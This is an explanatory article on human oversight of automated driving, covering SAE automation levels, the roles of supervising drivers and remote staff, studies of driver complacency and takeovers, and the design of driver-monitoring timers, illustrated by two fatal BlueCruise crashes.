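# Human oversight of automated driving and how variable traffic shapes its design

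## Levels of automation, human roles and what varies in traffic

Human oversight of automated driving is the work people do to watch, correct, replace or advise a system that steers a car and controls its speed. In most cars with such a system, the person at the wheel has to watch the road throughout, but in a few they may look away until the car signals for help. Companies that test driverless cars often put trained employees on board, and companies that run driverless taxis have remote staff who respond when a car gets stuck. How hard these jobs are depends a good deal on the traffic. A slow motorway queue in daylight and a badly lit street full of motorcycles place quite different demands on the machine and the person.

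### The driving task and the six levels

Engineers, regulators and journalists mostly describe these systems on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published the scale in 2014 as J3016. The current edition dates from April 2021, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, January 2026) still treated the scale as the prevalent classification.

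The scale is based on the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides this work into six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres such as overtaking; and making the car noticeable with lights, horn or gestures. The task excludes choosing a destination, route or departure time. The levels cover only systems that do some of this work continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's job, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0.

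| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | If the system cannot go on | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No system limits |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Within set limits |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Within set limits |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Fallback user takes over | Within set limits |
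| 4, driverless operation (SAE: "high") | System | System | System | Within set limits |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The role of the person in the car changes most at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the system takes over monitoring the road from the driver but still needs a person ready to take control. At Level 4, it no longer needs that backup.

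A level applies to a feature rather than a whole car, so one car may offer several levels. The level reflects what the maker designed the feature to do. SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, and that misuse does not change it. For example, a Level 3 feature is still designed to rely on its user, even if that user falls asleep. The level numbers are not a ranking, though people commonly read them as one.

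### Operating limits and the minimal risk manoeuvre

The "set limits" in the table are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which a maker designs a system to work. In California, for example, the state's motor vehicle department allows Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system only on freeways in four metropolitan areas and on two interstate routes towards Nevada, by day, in good weather and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to World Journal's November 2026 news report *時速85英里 12月起賓士擴大放雙手自駕 駕駛須負全責*.

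Some of these conditions can change within seconds, but not every change ends the automated drive. SAE describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. Where the lines have faded for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving for a while using its map, its other sensors and the car ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it issues a takeover request, the signal for a person to resume driving. How makers prove such limits and how a car detects that it is reaching one are separate engineering problems.

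A minimal risk manoeuvre is the slowing, stopping or pulling over that the system carries out to end the drive if nobody takes over. It leads to what SAE calls the "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 4 system must be able to reach that condition by itself. A Level 3 system may reach it where there is a clear hard shoulder but not where there is none, which is why it needs a person. Some Level 3 cars stop in their lane with the hazard lights on when the user ignores a request to take over. SAE classes this separately, as a "failure mitigation strategy", but it affects the traffic behind in much the same way.

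### Four human roles

The driver of a Level 2 car has to supervise the system and notice what it misses, since by definition it cannot recognise or respond to every event, and it may give no alert when it fails to. If the car creeps too close to the one in front on a bend, for example, the driver has to see the gap closing and brake. The time to react depends on the traffic and the road, and a system with a failed camera may switch off at the moment it displays the fault. The driver is responsible for the driving throughout, including when their hands are off the wheel.

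The fallback user of a Level 3 car only has to respond to a takeover request or an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre. SAE calls this being "receptive" and distinguishes it from monitoring, much as a person can hear a fire alarm without watching it. After the request, the system should keep driving for at least several seconds, though experiments have to establish how long people need. The system does all the driving until the user takes over, and liability tends to rest with whoever is responsible for the driving. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards. The law seems less settled on crashes that follow an unanswered request.

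Safety operators are trained employees who ride in test or early-service vehicles and can intervene. SAE classifies a feature designed for Level 4 as Level 4 even during road tests, when a test driver has to supervise it. The operator therefore has to keep watch as a supervising driver does, with no greater guarantee of a warning, in a car labeled driverless. The operator is responsible for intervening, but how far the employer shares legal responsibility for the driving depends on local law and the facts of the case.

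Remote staff do two different jobs. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the system keeps driving. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant needs to notice what the system has misidentified, but the car is usually already waiting, so there is more time than a driver would have. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes in real time, is the driver in SAE's terms, and has only a driver's time to react. The distinction also affects the system's level of automation. A system that even occasionally needs a remote person to take over the driving when it fails is Level 3, regardless of how its maker classifies it. Common guidelines for training remote assistants are only now appearing, such as those that AVSC (2026),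 an industry consortium, published in August.

### One trip, several duties

Suppose a car has a Level 2 system for motorways and city streets and a Level 3 feature for motorway jams. Its owner drives manually until she is on the motorway, then switches on the Level 2 system at 110 km/h. Her feet are idle and her hands may be too, but she is still driving, so she has to notice if a lorry drifts towards her lane.

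Then traffic gets heavier and slows. The Level 3 feature becomes available, she turns it on, and she may read her messages. For the next 15 minutes, her only duty is to respond if the car alerts her to take over.

The queue reaches roadworks, where cones lead the traffic across the old lane markings. This is outside the feature's operating limits, so the car issues a takeover request. Within seconds she has to put the phone down, find out where the lane now goes, check who is beside her and steer. With the Level 2 system on, she could not have counted on a request and would have had to spot the cones herself. In a Level 4 taxi she would be a passenger and could go on reading while the car either stopped or, perhaps, asked a remote assistant for a path around the works.

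She leaves the motorway and uses the Level 2 system in the city. It brakes for traffic lights and makes turns, but she is a supervising driver again and must now watch for cyclists, parked vans and pedestrians. Over the trip, her duty fell almost to nothing in the jam and returned all at once at the cones, rather than shrinking steadily as the automation increased.

### What is on the road in late 2026

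Most of the activity is at Level 2. General Motors' Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on mapped roads while a monitoring system checks the driver. It is in roughly 750,000 vehicles in North America and is due in Europe in mid-December, according to InsideEVs' *Cadillac Is Bringing GM’s Super Cruise Hands-Free Driving System To Europe*. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets and motorways, is also Level 2, despite its name. Mercedes-Benz plans to let selected Californian customers try hands-free motorway driving at up to 85 miles (137 km) per hour from December. That system needs no state permit because the driver remains responsible for it, according to World Journal. In China, the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles is 70.5%, according to official figures reported in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous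 driving system safety*.

The German makers that were early to sell Level 3 have been pulling back from it. S&P Global reported in April 2026 that BMW was discontinuing its system in the revised 7 Series and that Mercedes would probably drop its own from the revised S-Class and EQS. The cars were expensive to equip, and the features worked in too few places for customers to care. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that Mercedes told journalists it had come to "regret" rushing Level 3. General Motors, by contrast, will introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

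Nobody sells a Level 5 car, but at Level 4, Waymo, Zoox and Nuro held California deployment permits in early November. Bhattacharjee reports in *Lucid CEO Responds to Tesla FSD Comparison* that the carmaker Lucid said its robotaxi project with Uber and Nuro had passed 100 vehicles on the road in August.

The crowding at Level 2 makes oversight harder. Kim and colleagues warn that users may struggle to tell a hands-free Level 2 system that changes lanes on its own from a Level 3 one, although only the Level 2 system requires them to watch the road. They also cite a survey, taken before any Level 3 car had reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

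### What varies in traffic

A level of automation specifies who does each part of the driving, but not how hard that part is. SAE International notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology.

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed:

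TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂)

Here d is the gap, v₁ is the car's speed and v₂ is the speed, in the same direction, of whatever is ahead of it. A car travelling at 120 km/h, 100 metres behind a queue moving at 30 km/h, closes the gap at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, so its time to collision is 4 seconds. This calculation assumes that both speeds stay constant and is useful only when the gap is closing.

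Situation awareness is knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. At the roadworks, it means seeing the cones, understanding that the left lane is closing and expecting the van on the left to move over. Someone who looks up from a phone may see the van immediately but take a while to work out what it is about to do.

With these distinctions, we can sort the main kinds of variability by whom they burden, but only roughly, because different kinds often occur together.

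Higher traffic density (more vehicles per kilometre of lane) mainly makes the task harder for the human, at least on motorways. A slow queue is fairly easy for a machine because speeds are low, all the vehicles are going the same way and there is a car to follow. A person who has just taken over must find each extra vehicle and predict what it will do, and the lane they could have escaped into may be full.

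A wide mix of vehicle types is mainly a problem for the automated system. Local drivers have seen thousands of handcarts and overloaded motorcycles, but the software has to recognise them and predict how they will move. Weak lane discipline also affects the system first, because software designed for vehicles that follow lanes will misjudge those that don't. But at Level 2, the supervising driver soon has to correct the system's mistakes.

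Road type affects how difficult driving is for an automated system. A controlled-access motorway has no junctions with crossing traffic and normally no pedestrians, which is why many systems are designed to operate there first. City streets have both, and they also give a supervising driver less time to catch an error, so using a Level 2 system in town is harder for both the system and the driver.

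Rain, glare and darkness impair both cameras and human eyes, so the person may be least able to help just when the system needs it. Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light, can give the system some advantage in the dark. Some conditions are too severe for either a person or a system to drive in, and SAE does not require even a Level 5 car to drive through a white-out or across glare ice.

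Once the automated system has detected a problem, rare events such as closures and emergency scenes are handled mainly by humans. For example, when a police officer waves traffic towards an exit, the gesture overrides the road markings and perhaps the map. The person who has to interpret it may be a supervising driver who had no warning, or a remote assistant watching a camera feed. While the car waits for the remote assistant's answer, it may block an ambulance even if its passenger is safe.

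## How drivers supervise a partly automated car

On most trips, a driver supervising a Level 2 car has little or nothing to correct. Well before anyone sold a car that could steer itself, psychologists had reasons to doubt that this makes the job easy.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of supervising automation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to replace them. Operators are then left with the tasks that designers couldn't automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at both monitoring and taking over, and automation makes them worse.

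Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Relying on a system more than its abilities justify is called over-trust, or complacency.

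Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without practice. An operator who is only watching lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to act on. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the job requires more skill than usual.

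Not all of this applies to cars. A busy street changes far more than a row of steady dials, and most drivers have years of practice at watching traffic, so nobody should treat half an hour as a limit for driving. A long, empty motorway is closer to the control room Bainbridge described, but a plant operator may have minutes to work out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers couldn't provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. Level 2 driving fits poorly with that advice because it relies on the driver to respond to such failures.

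People are also a large part of why such systems work as well as they do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, criticizes specialists for treating human variability as a liability when few of their own remedies would work without it. Supervising drivers catch a great many errors, but safety depends on how many they miss.

### A simple model of missed errors

Call a system error critical if the driver has to step in to keep the car safe, and unprotected if the driver doesn't. Then:

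unprotected errors per mile = critical system errors per mile × probability that the driver misses one

Improving a system may not make the car safer if the driver comes to rely on it and misses more of its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes one critical error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1 in 100 of these errors, so one error per 100,000 miles goes uncaught. If engineers cut the error rate to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver now misses 1 in 10, one error per 100,000 miles still goes uncaught.

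Making the system more reliable improves safety only if the share of errors the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. That share can't exceed 100%, so a large enough improvement will help. In this example, a system that errs less than once per 100,000 miles is safer than the original even with the driver asleep. A smaller improvement can reduce safety if the driver stops paying attention while the system still needs supervision.

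Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month would encounter a critical error about once a month with the first system and about once every ten months with the second. After months without an error, the driver may stop expecting one and pay less attention.

The model leaves a lot out. It gives every error the same chance of going unnoticed, but a slow drift across an empty lane is surely easier to correct than a failure to respond to a stationary lorry that appears from behind a van. Heavy traffic could raise both terms by confusing the system and leaving the driver less time. An unprotected error also doesn't always end in a crash, since other people may get out of the way.

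The evidence that drivers miss more errors as systems become more reliable is mostly indirect. A direct test would give similar drivers systems of different reliability on the same roads and count the errors they missed, but critical errors are so rare in good systems that the drivers would have to cover an enormous distance. Researchers have instead staged a single failure after a long, smooth drive, or filmed what drivers do with their eyes and hands over several weeks.

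### Drivers who watched the object and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers for *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used video of 76 of those drivers to time each reaction.

Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself but was driven by a person in the back seat, a set-up that researchers call Wizard of Oz. It followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise throughout and given them examples of what the system couldn't handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 drivers had classroom training on this. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly left the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres ahead, roughly 3 seconds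 away. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, and the object had also been in view for a few seconds from a crest further back. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked, about half never started to steer, and a third never put a hand on the wheel. Requiring hands on the wheel made no visible difference, since 9 of 30 drivers crashed with the requirement and 12 of 46 without it.

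The drivers who crashed differed from those who didn't in what they expected the car to do. Afterwards, the drivers rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle the object. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same point, some 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the high-trust drivers saw the object growing in the windscreen but didn't steer sooner because they were waiting for the car to act.

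This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence for the second term of the model, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, so a person who had just hit a balloon car may have remembered more trust than she had felt. An earlier analysis of the same drivers, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, avoids that problem by using gaze data from before the event. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. So looking away did matter, though mostly as a sign that the driver had already handed the job to the car.

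The track had no other traffic, and all 76 drivers used the automation, so the 28% can't be compared with a crash rate for manual driving. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time to collision, in hands-off Level 2 than when they drove themselves.

If expectation is the trouble, giving the driver some steering to do might help more than asking for a hand on the wheel. Some cars let the driver make small corrections within the lane without switching the system off. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reports a survey in which owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make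 most drivers nervous. What people say they would do in a tense moment is only a rough guide to what they do.

### What drivers do over several weeks

Researchers can't observe a habit forming in half an hour on a closed track, so IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent instrumented cars to volunteers.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 drivers from the Boston area who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that is meant to be used with a hand on the wheel. Analysts coded video from motorway-type roads for driving with both hands off the wheel and for visual-manual distraction, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen or eating. In the second fortnight, drivers had higher odds of doing these things with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the three groups of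 drivers also had higher odds in the second fortnight than in the first, while the third group did these things often from the start.

Across all coded driving, both manual and automated, drivers in the first group spent 13.4% of the time on visual-manual tasks, compared with 11.8% in the second group and 22.6% in the third. Drivers in every group had both hands off the wheel less than 1% of the time.

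The trial also provided an unplanned, imperfect test of the effect of reliability. Between the first and second groups, Volvo updated the software so that the steering stayed on through curves and past exits where it used to cut out. By these totals, the second group was no more distracted than the first, which doesn't fit the idea that a more capable system always increases distraction. The third group seemed much more distracted, but its training had stressed the system's benefits, and Volvo had also changed the hands-on warnings by then. With nine or ten people in a group, nobody can separate the effects of these changes from ordinary differences between drivers.

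Tesla drivers adapted in a more calculating way, learning how long they could get away with not paying attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation through a month with Autopilot, using data from MIT's Advanced Vehicle Technology (AVT) study. The cars issued 3,858 attention reminders over 1,233 trips, about three per trip. As the weeks passed, drivers answered the reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things, which set off more first-stage reminders. On 16 occasions, a driver ignored the reminders for so long that the car slowed down and locked Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

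Twelve of the 14 were men. These cars also measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel, so the numbers may not hold for cars that use a camera. The pattern is still believable. A driver in Nordhoff (2024), *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and ended the assistance.

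Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), however, found in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* that drivers handled their smartphones more with each week of the study, whether or not the automation was on. Some of the apparent growth in trust in automation may therefore be drivers getting used to an unfamiliar car. The Volvo trial partly addresses this possibility because it compared Pilot Assist with manual driving by the same people. The Tesla analysis can't address it because it looked only at what happened around Autopilot's reminders. On balance, partial automation seems likely to add to distraction for many drivers, but the size of the effect is uncertain and clearly varies between groups.

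### What a takeover record can show

Supervising a partly automated car involves intervening as well as paying attention. Drivers intervene often, mostly for reasons that have little to do with danger. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked 17 Porsche employees to commute for a week with a system that controlled speed but not steering, and to dictate the reason for each intervention. They logged 3,335 interventions in 4,334 km, about 20 per trip. Most often the system was working as designed and the driver wanted something else, such as more speed in a bend, so the number of takeovers is a poor measure of system errors. Other interventions were for situations outside the system's limits, such as red lights, or for wrong map or sensor data.

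Wang and Zhou (2026) faced the same problem on a larger scale in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Their ADAS-TO dataset (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems) contains 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, centred on the moment the assistance switches off, and combines forward video with data on speed, steering, pedals and the vehicle ahead. The recordings come from cars running openpilot, driving software from comma.ai. In about a third of the clips, openpilot was controlling the car. In the rest, the manufacturer's system was in control and openpilot only recorded.

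About 60% of the clips showed a driver turning, changing lanes or stopping for a light or sign. Wang and Zhou excluded these and unclear cases, keeping 6,206 reviewed events in which the car was just staying in its lane or following traffic. The sorting involved some judgement, and when they relabelled 325 clips blind, the new labels matched the old ones 79% of the time.

In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, typically by only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake is a normal way to switch the assistance off, so much of that gap is just the time the car takes to register the pedal. Acting first therefore does not necessarily mean the driver was especially alert. It does mean that a log that dates a takeover from the disengagement often misses the driver's first action. Most of these drivers were also not responding to a request to take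 over, which is a different task.

The danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance ended. In 78.5% of these, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision across events was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts had eased within about 2.1 seconds and three quarters within five, but they had to make assumptions about the many cases in which the recording stopped tracking the vehicle ahead.

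A driver can respond adequately even while the time to collision is falling. In the earlier example, a car is 100 metres behind a slow queue, with 4 seconds to collision. If the driver brakes at once at a steady 4 m/s², the car matches the queue's speed with about 22 metres to spare, but the time to collision still drops to about 3.3 seconds over the first three seconds before it recovers. To make it rise immediately, the driver would have to brake harder than 6.25 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Many of the recorded drivers were probably braking adequately while their time to collision fell. The recordings can't show what would have happened had the system stayed on.

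### Where the critical takeovers happened

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. They selected these using warning signs such as a time to collision under 2 seconds, braking harder than 5 m/s² or a car well off the centre of its lane. The table gives the main traffic contexts, and one takeover can have several.

| Context | Events | Share of the 749 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43.1% |
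| Sharp bend | 122 | 16.3% |
| Large or very close vehicle nearby | 107 | 14.3% |
| Sudden cut-in by another vehicle | 82 | 10.9% |
| Merge, split or change in the lane lines | 69 | 9.2% |
| Lane lines hard to see | 58 | 7.7% |
| Oncoming traffic | 29 | 3.9% |

In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the video shows a vehicle in the car's path that is missing from the logged data, appears there late or is described inconsistently. The manufacturers' systems don't report which vehicle they are tracking, so the system may have failed to detect it, or the fault could equally lie in the recording.

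In 40% of the rapid-closing cases, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover, and in 17% the driver braked harder than 5 m/s². These events were chosen partly for their low margins and hard braking, so the figures don't represent ordinary takeovers.

### A formula for how drivers brake

To describe the braking, Wang and Zhou fitted a formula for car-following from 1961, the Gazis-Herman-Rothery model, to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle. Its main ingredient is looming, the closing speed divided by the gap, which is one divided by the time to collision. Looming is high when a vehicle ahead is swelling quickly in the windscreen. The fitted version is:

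braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × L

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, s is the gap in metres and L is looming. The model uses the gap and looming from about a third of a second earlier. This delay includes the car's own lag, so it isn't a reaction time. Doubling the looming doubles the braking. For the same looming, drivers brake harder at higher speeds and a little harder when the gap is short. A driver travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 50 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 5 m/s, would brake at about 1.7 m/s². At 15 m/s, with the same gap and closing speed, the driver would brake at about 1.0 m/s².

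The model typically predicted the gap to the vehicle ahead over the next five seconds to within 1.34 metres for drivers it hadn't been fitted to, given that vehicle's actual movement. Another car-following model did about as well, so this accuracy doesn't prove that drivers respond to looming itself.

Wang and Zhou then applied the model to the seconds before the takeover. For 1,887 episodes of closing, 308 of which ended in a disengagement within three seconds, they compared the looming the assisted car had produced with the looming expected if a typical human had been braking for the past second. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming beyond this human reference, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher. People tend to step in when the car lets a gap shrink in a way that a person wouldn't. The measure adds little to prediction, since the chance of correctly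 ranking a moment with a disengagement above a moment without one rose only from 75.6% to 76.5%.

This fits the Volvo experiments rather well. Drivers seem to have a sense of how fast a gap should close, and they may tolerate faster closing when they trust the car. But ADAS-TO can't be used to test that idea, because its clips include no video of the driver and no measure of trust.

The sample has other limits because of how Wang and Zhou collected it. Much of it comes from volunteers who run openpilot in their own cars and share their drives, and who probably know more about driver assistance than the average owner. Most of the recordings are from North America, and some drivers contributed far more than others. Openpilot's control and the manufacturers' also respond differently to a driver's input, which affects when disengagement happens.

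The dataset's most serious gap for the missed-error model is that every clip begins with a takeover. If a driver does not notice an error and never takes over, there is no clip. The dataset also lacks the total distance driven with assistance on, so researchers cannot use it to calculate the rate of critical errors or the share that drivers miss.

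## Driver monitoring and attention warnings

Driver monitoring systems use sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and warn a driver who isn't. This can help even when the car fails to detect an obstacle, because it may still detect that the driver isn't looking. In the missed-error model, monitoring should lower the share of critical errors that drivers miss, but it doesn't change how often the errors happen.

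### From the steering wheel to the warning

The older method checks for hands on the wheel. A torque sensor measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. A driver who holds it lightly on a straight road may apply too little force to register and have to nudge it. A capacitive sensor in the rim senses the change in an electric field when a hand touches it, so it can detect a light grip.

Newer systems add a camera that faces the driver, with infrared lamps that light the face at night without dazzling anyone. The software finds the face and works out which way the head points from the positions of features such as the eyes and nose. If the pupils are visible, it also estimates gaze direction. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), the test rules of Europe's main car-safety rating programme, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements,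 in which mostly the eyes do. Software that tracks only the head will miss a driver who reads a phone in her lap while still facing the road.

The software then sorts each gaze into a zone. Ford's version is unusually well documented because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined it after two fatal collisions, each involving a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), the zones include the windscreen, centre screen, instrument display, front side windows and footwells. The software treats only gazes at the windscreen as attentive.

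A camera can look for signs of drowsiness, such as drooping or closed eyelids, but Ford didn't design the one in these cars to do so. Ford's drowsiness warning responds to irregular steering instead, so it works only while the driver is steering and is unavailable when BlueCruise is on.

When the software classes a driver's gaze as off the road, it starts a timer. Suppose a driver using BlueCruise at 120 km/h looks down at the centre screen. After 5 seconds, in which the car travels about 167 metres, a chime sounds and a message appears in the instrument display. If she keeps looking away, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert she can feel. Finally, it brakes, either to 10 km/h or to a complete stop, depending partly on whether it can detect the lane lines.

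The sequence is slower if she is looking at the instrument display. The first alert is then only a message on that display, and the chime follows 3 seconds later, by which time the car has gone about 267 metres. BlueCruise also has a hands-required mode, which checks steering torque as well as gaze. In that mode, the first hands-off alert comes after 15 seconds, or half a kilometre at this speed.

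### The same steps under UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems ("driver control assistance systems" in the regulation) in countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules. The original text is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). A UN committee adopted the latest version, the 02 series of amendments, in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

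Under the regulation, a hands-free system is one that may withhold "hands-on requests", which are prompts to put hands on the wheel. The 02 series covers manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, both away from motorways and while it is withholding these requests. It also calls for stronger monitoring and warnings, and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

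GlobalAutoRegs reports that a separate proposal, from April 2026, would let cars approved under the previous series withhold hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. Its summary of the definition lists several conditions for such roads, including no junctions, railway crossings or marked pedestrian crossings at road level.

Another set of proposed changes, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes two timings for the start of the escalation. Suppose a driver travelling at 130 km/h with her hands in her lap looks at the dashboard. The system can count that look as attention to the driving for at most 3 seconds, or 108 metres, and then has to treat her as visually disengaged. To count as re-engaged, she must look back for at least 200 milliseconds, during which the car travels about 7 metres. If she never responds to the warnings, the last step is a "driver unavailability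 response", in which the car stops by itself and may change lanes first if it is able to.

The 200-millisecond glance is a minimum, so manufacturers could require a longer one. But Ford's timer, which the NTSB criticised, resets after a glance of the same length.

Two governments had doubts about the amendments as a whole. At the January 2026 drafting session, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each new series added uses and wasn't meant to correct safety deficiencies, which doesn't really answer the question. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but warned that the hands-off provisions might bring these systems too close to automated driving. Kim and colleagues raised the same worry about drivers who can't tell Level 2 from Level 3.

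China also said at that session that it was still developing a national standard for Level 2 systems. Since these systems are so common there, the standard's driver monitoring requirements may matter as much as the UN text.

### What the sensors miss

A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. In the Volvo test-track experiments, drivers who had to keep a hand on the wheel hit the obstacle about as often as those who didn't have to. Drivers can also easily fool a steering-torque sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel, and IIHS now tries this when it rates cars. In 2020, NTSB was still pressing six carmakers that relied on steering torque alone to find a better way to detect attention.

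Cameras are harder to fool, but they only measure where drivers are looking. Nearly all the Volvo drivers who crashed were looking at the road, so a monitoring system like Ford's would have classed them as attentive.

Sunglasses can hide the driver's eyes from the camera completely. Whether they do depends on how much infrared light the lenses let through, so glasses that look dark to a person may be clear to the camera. Euro NCAP expects a system to keep working when the lenses pass more than 70% of the light the camera uses. For lenses that pass less than 15%, the car only has to tell the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working. The same rule applies to caps, long fringes, heavy eyelash make-up and a hand at the top of the wheel.

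### How much looking away a timer allows

A timer that restarts after every brief look at the road may hardly limit distraction. Suppose the car warns after T seconds of continuous looking away, and a look of r seconds at the road resets the timer. A driver who always glances up just in time can avoid every warning while looking away for this share of the drive:

share = T / (T + r)

With Ford's settings, T is 5 seconds and r is 0.2 seconds, so the share is 5/5.2, or 96%. The table compares this with other possible rules. The last two rows use a cumulative count, which adds up separate looks away.

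| Rule | Largest share of time looking away without a warning |
|---|---|
| 5-second limit, 0.2-second look resets it | 96% |
| 3-second limit, 0.2-second look resets it | 94% |
| 5-second limit, 2-second look resets it | 71% |
| 10 seconds in any 30, and no reset | 33% |
| 10 seconds in any 30, but a 2-second look resets the count | about 79% |

The final row assumes four 2.5-second glances away from the road, 0.2 seconds apart, followed by 2 seconds looking at the road. These patterns show that shortening the limit from 5 seconds to 3 does very little by itself, although drivers are unlikely to keep any of them up for a whole journey. A longer reset helps more, and a cumulative count helps most if drivers can't reset it too easily.

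### Two BlueCruise crashes

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda was stopped ahead in the same lane. The car in front of the Mach-E swerved around it, but the Mach-E hit the Honda without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

The monitoring module had saved the last 5 seconds of the Ford driver's gaze. He spent 4 of those seconds looking at the centre screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road restarted the timer, so the car gave no alert in those 5 seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

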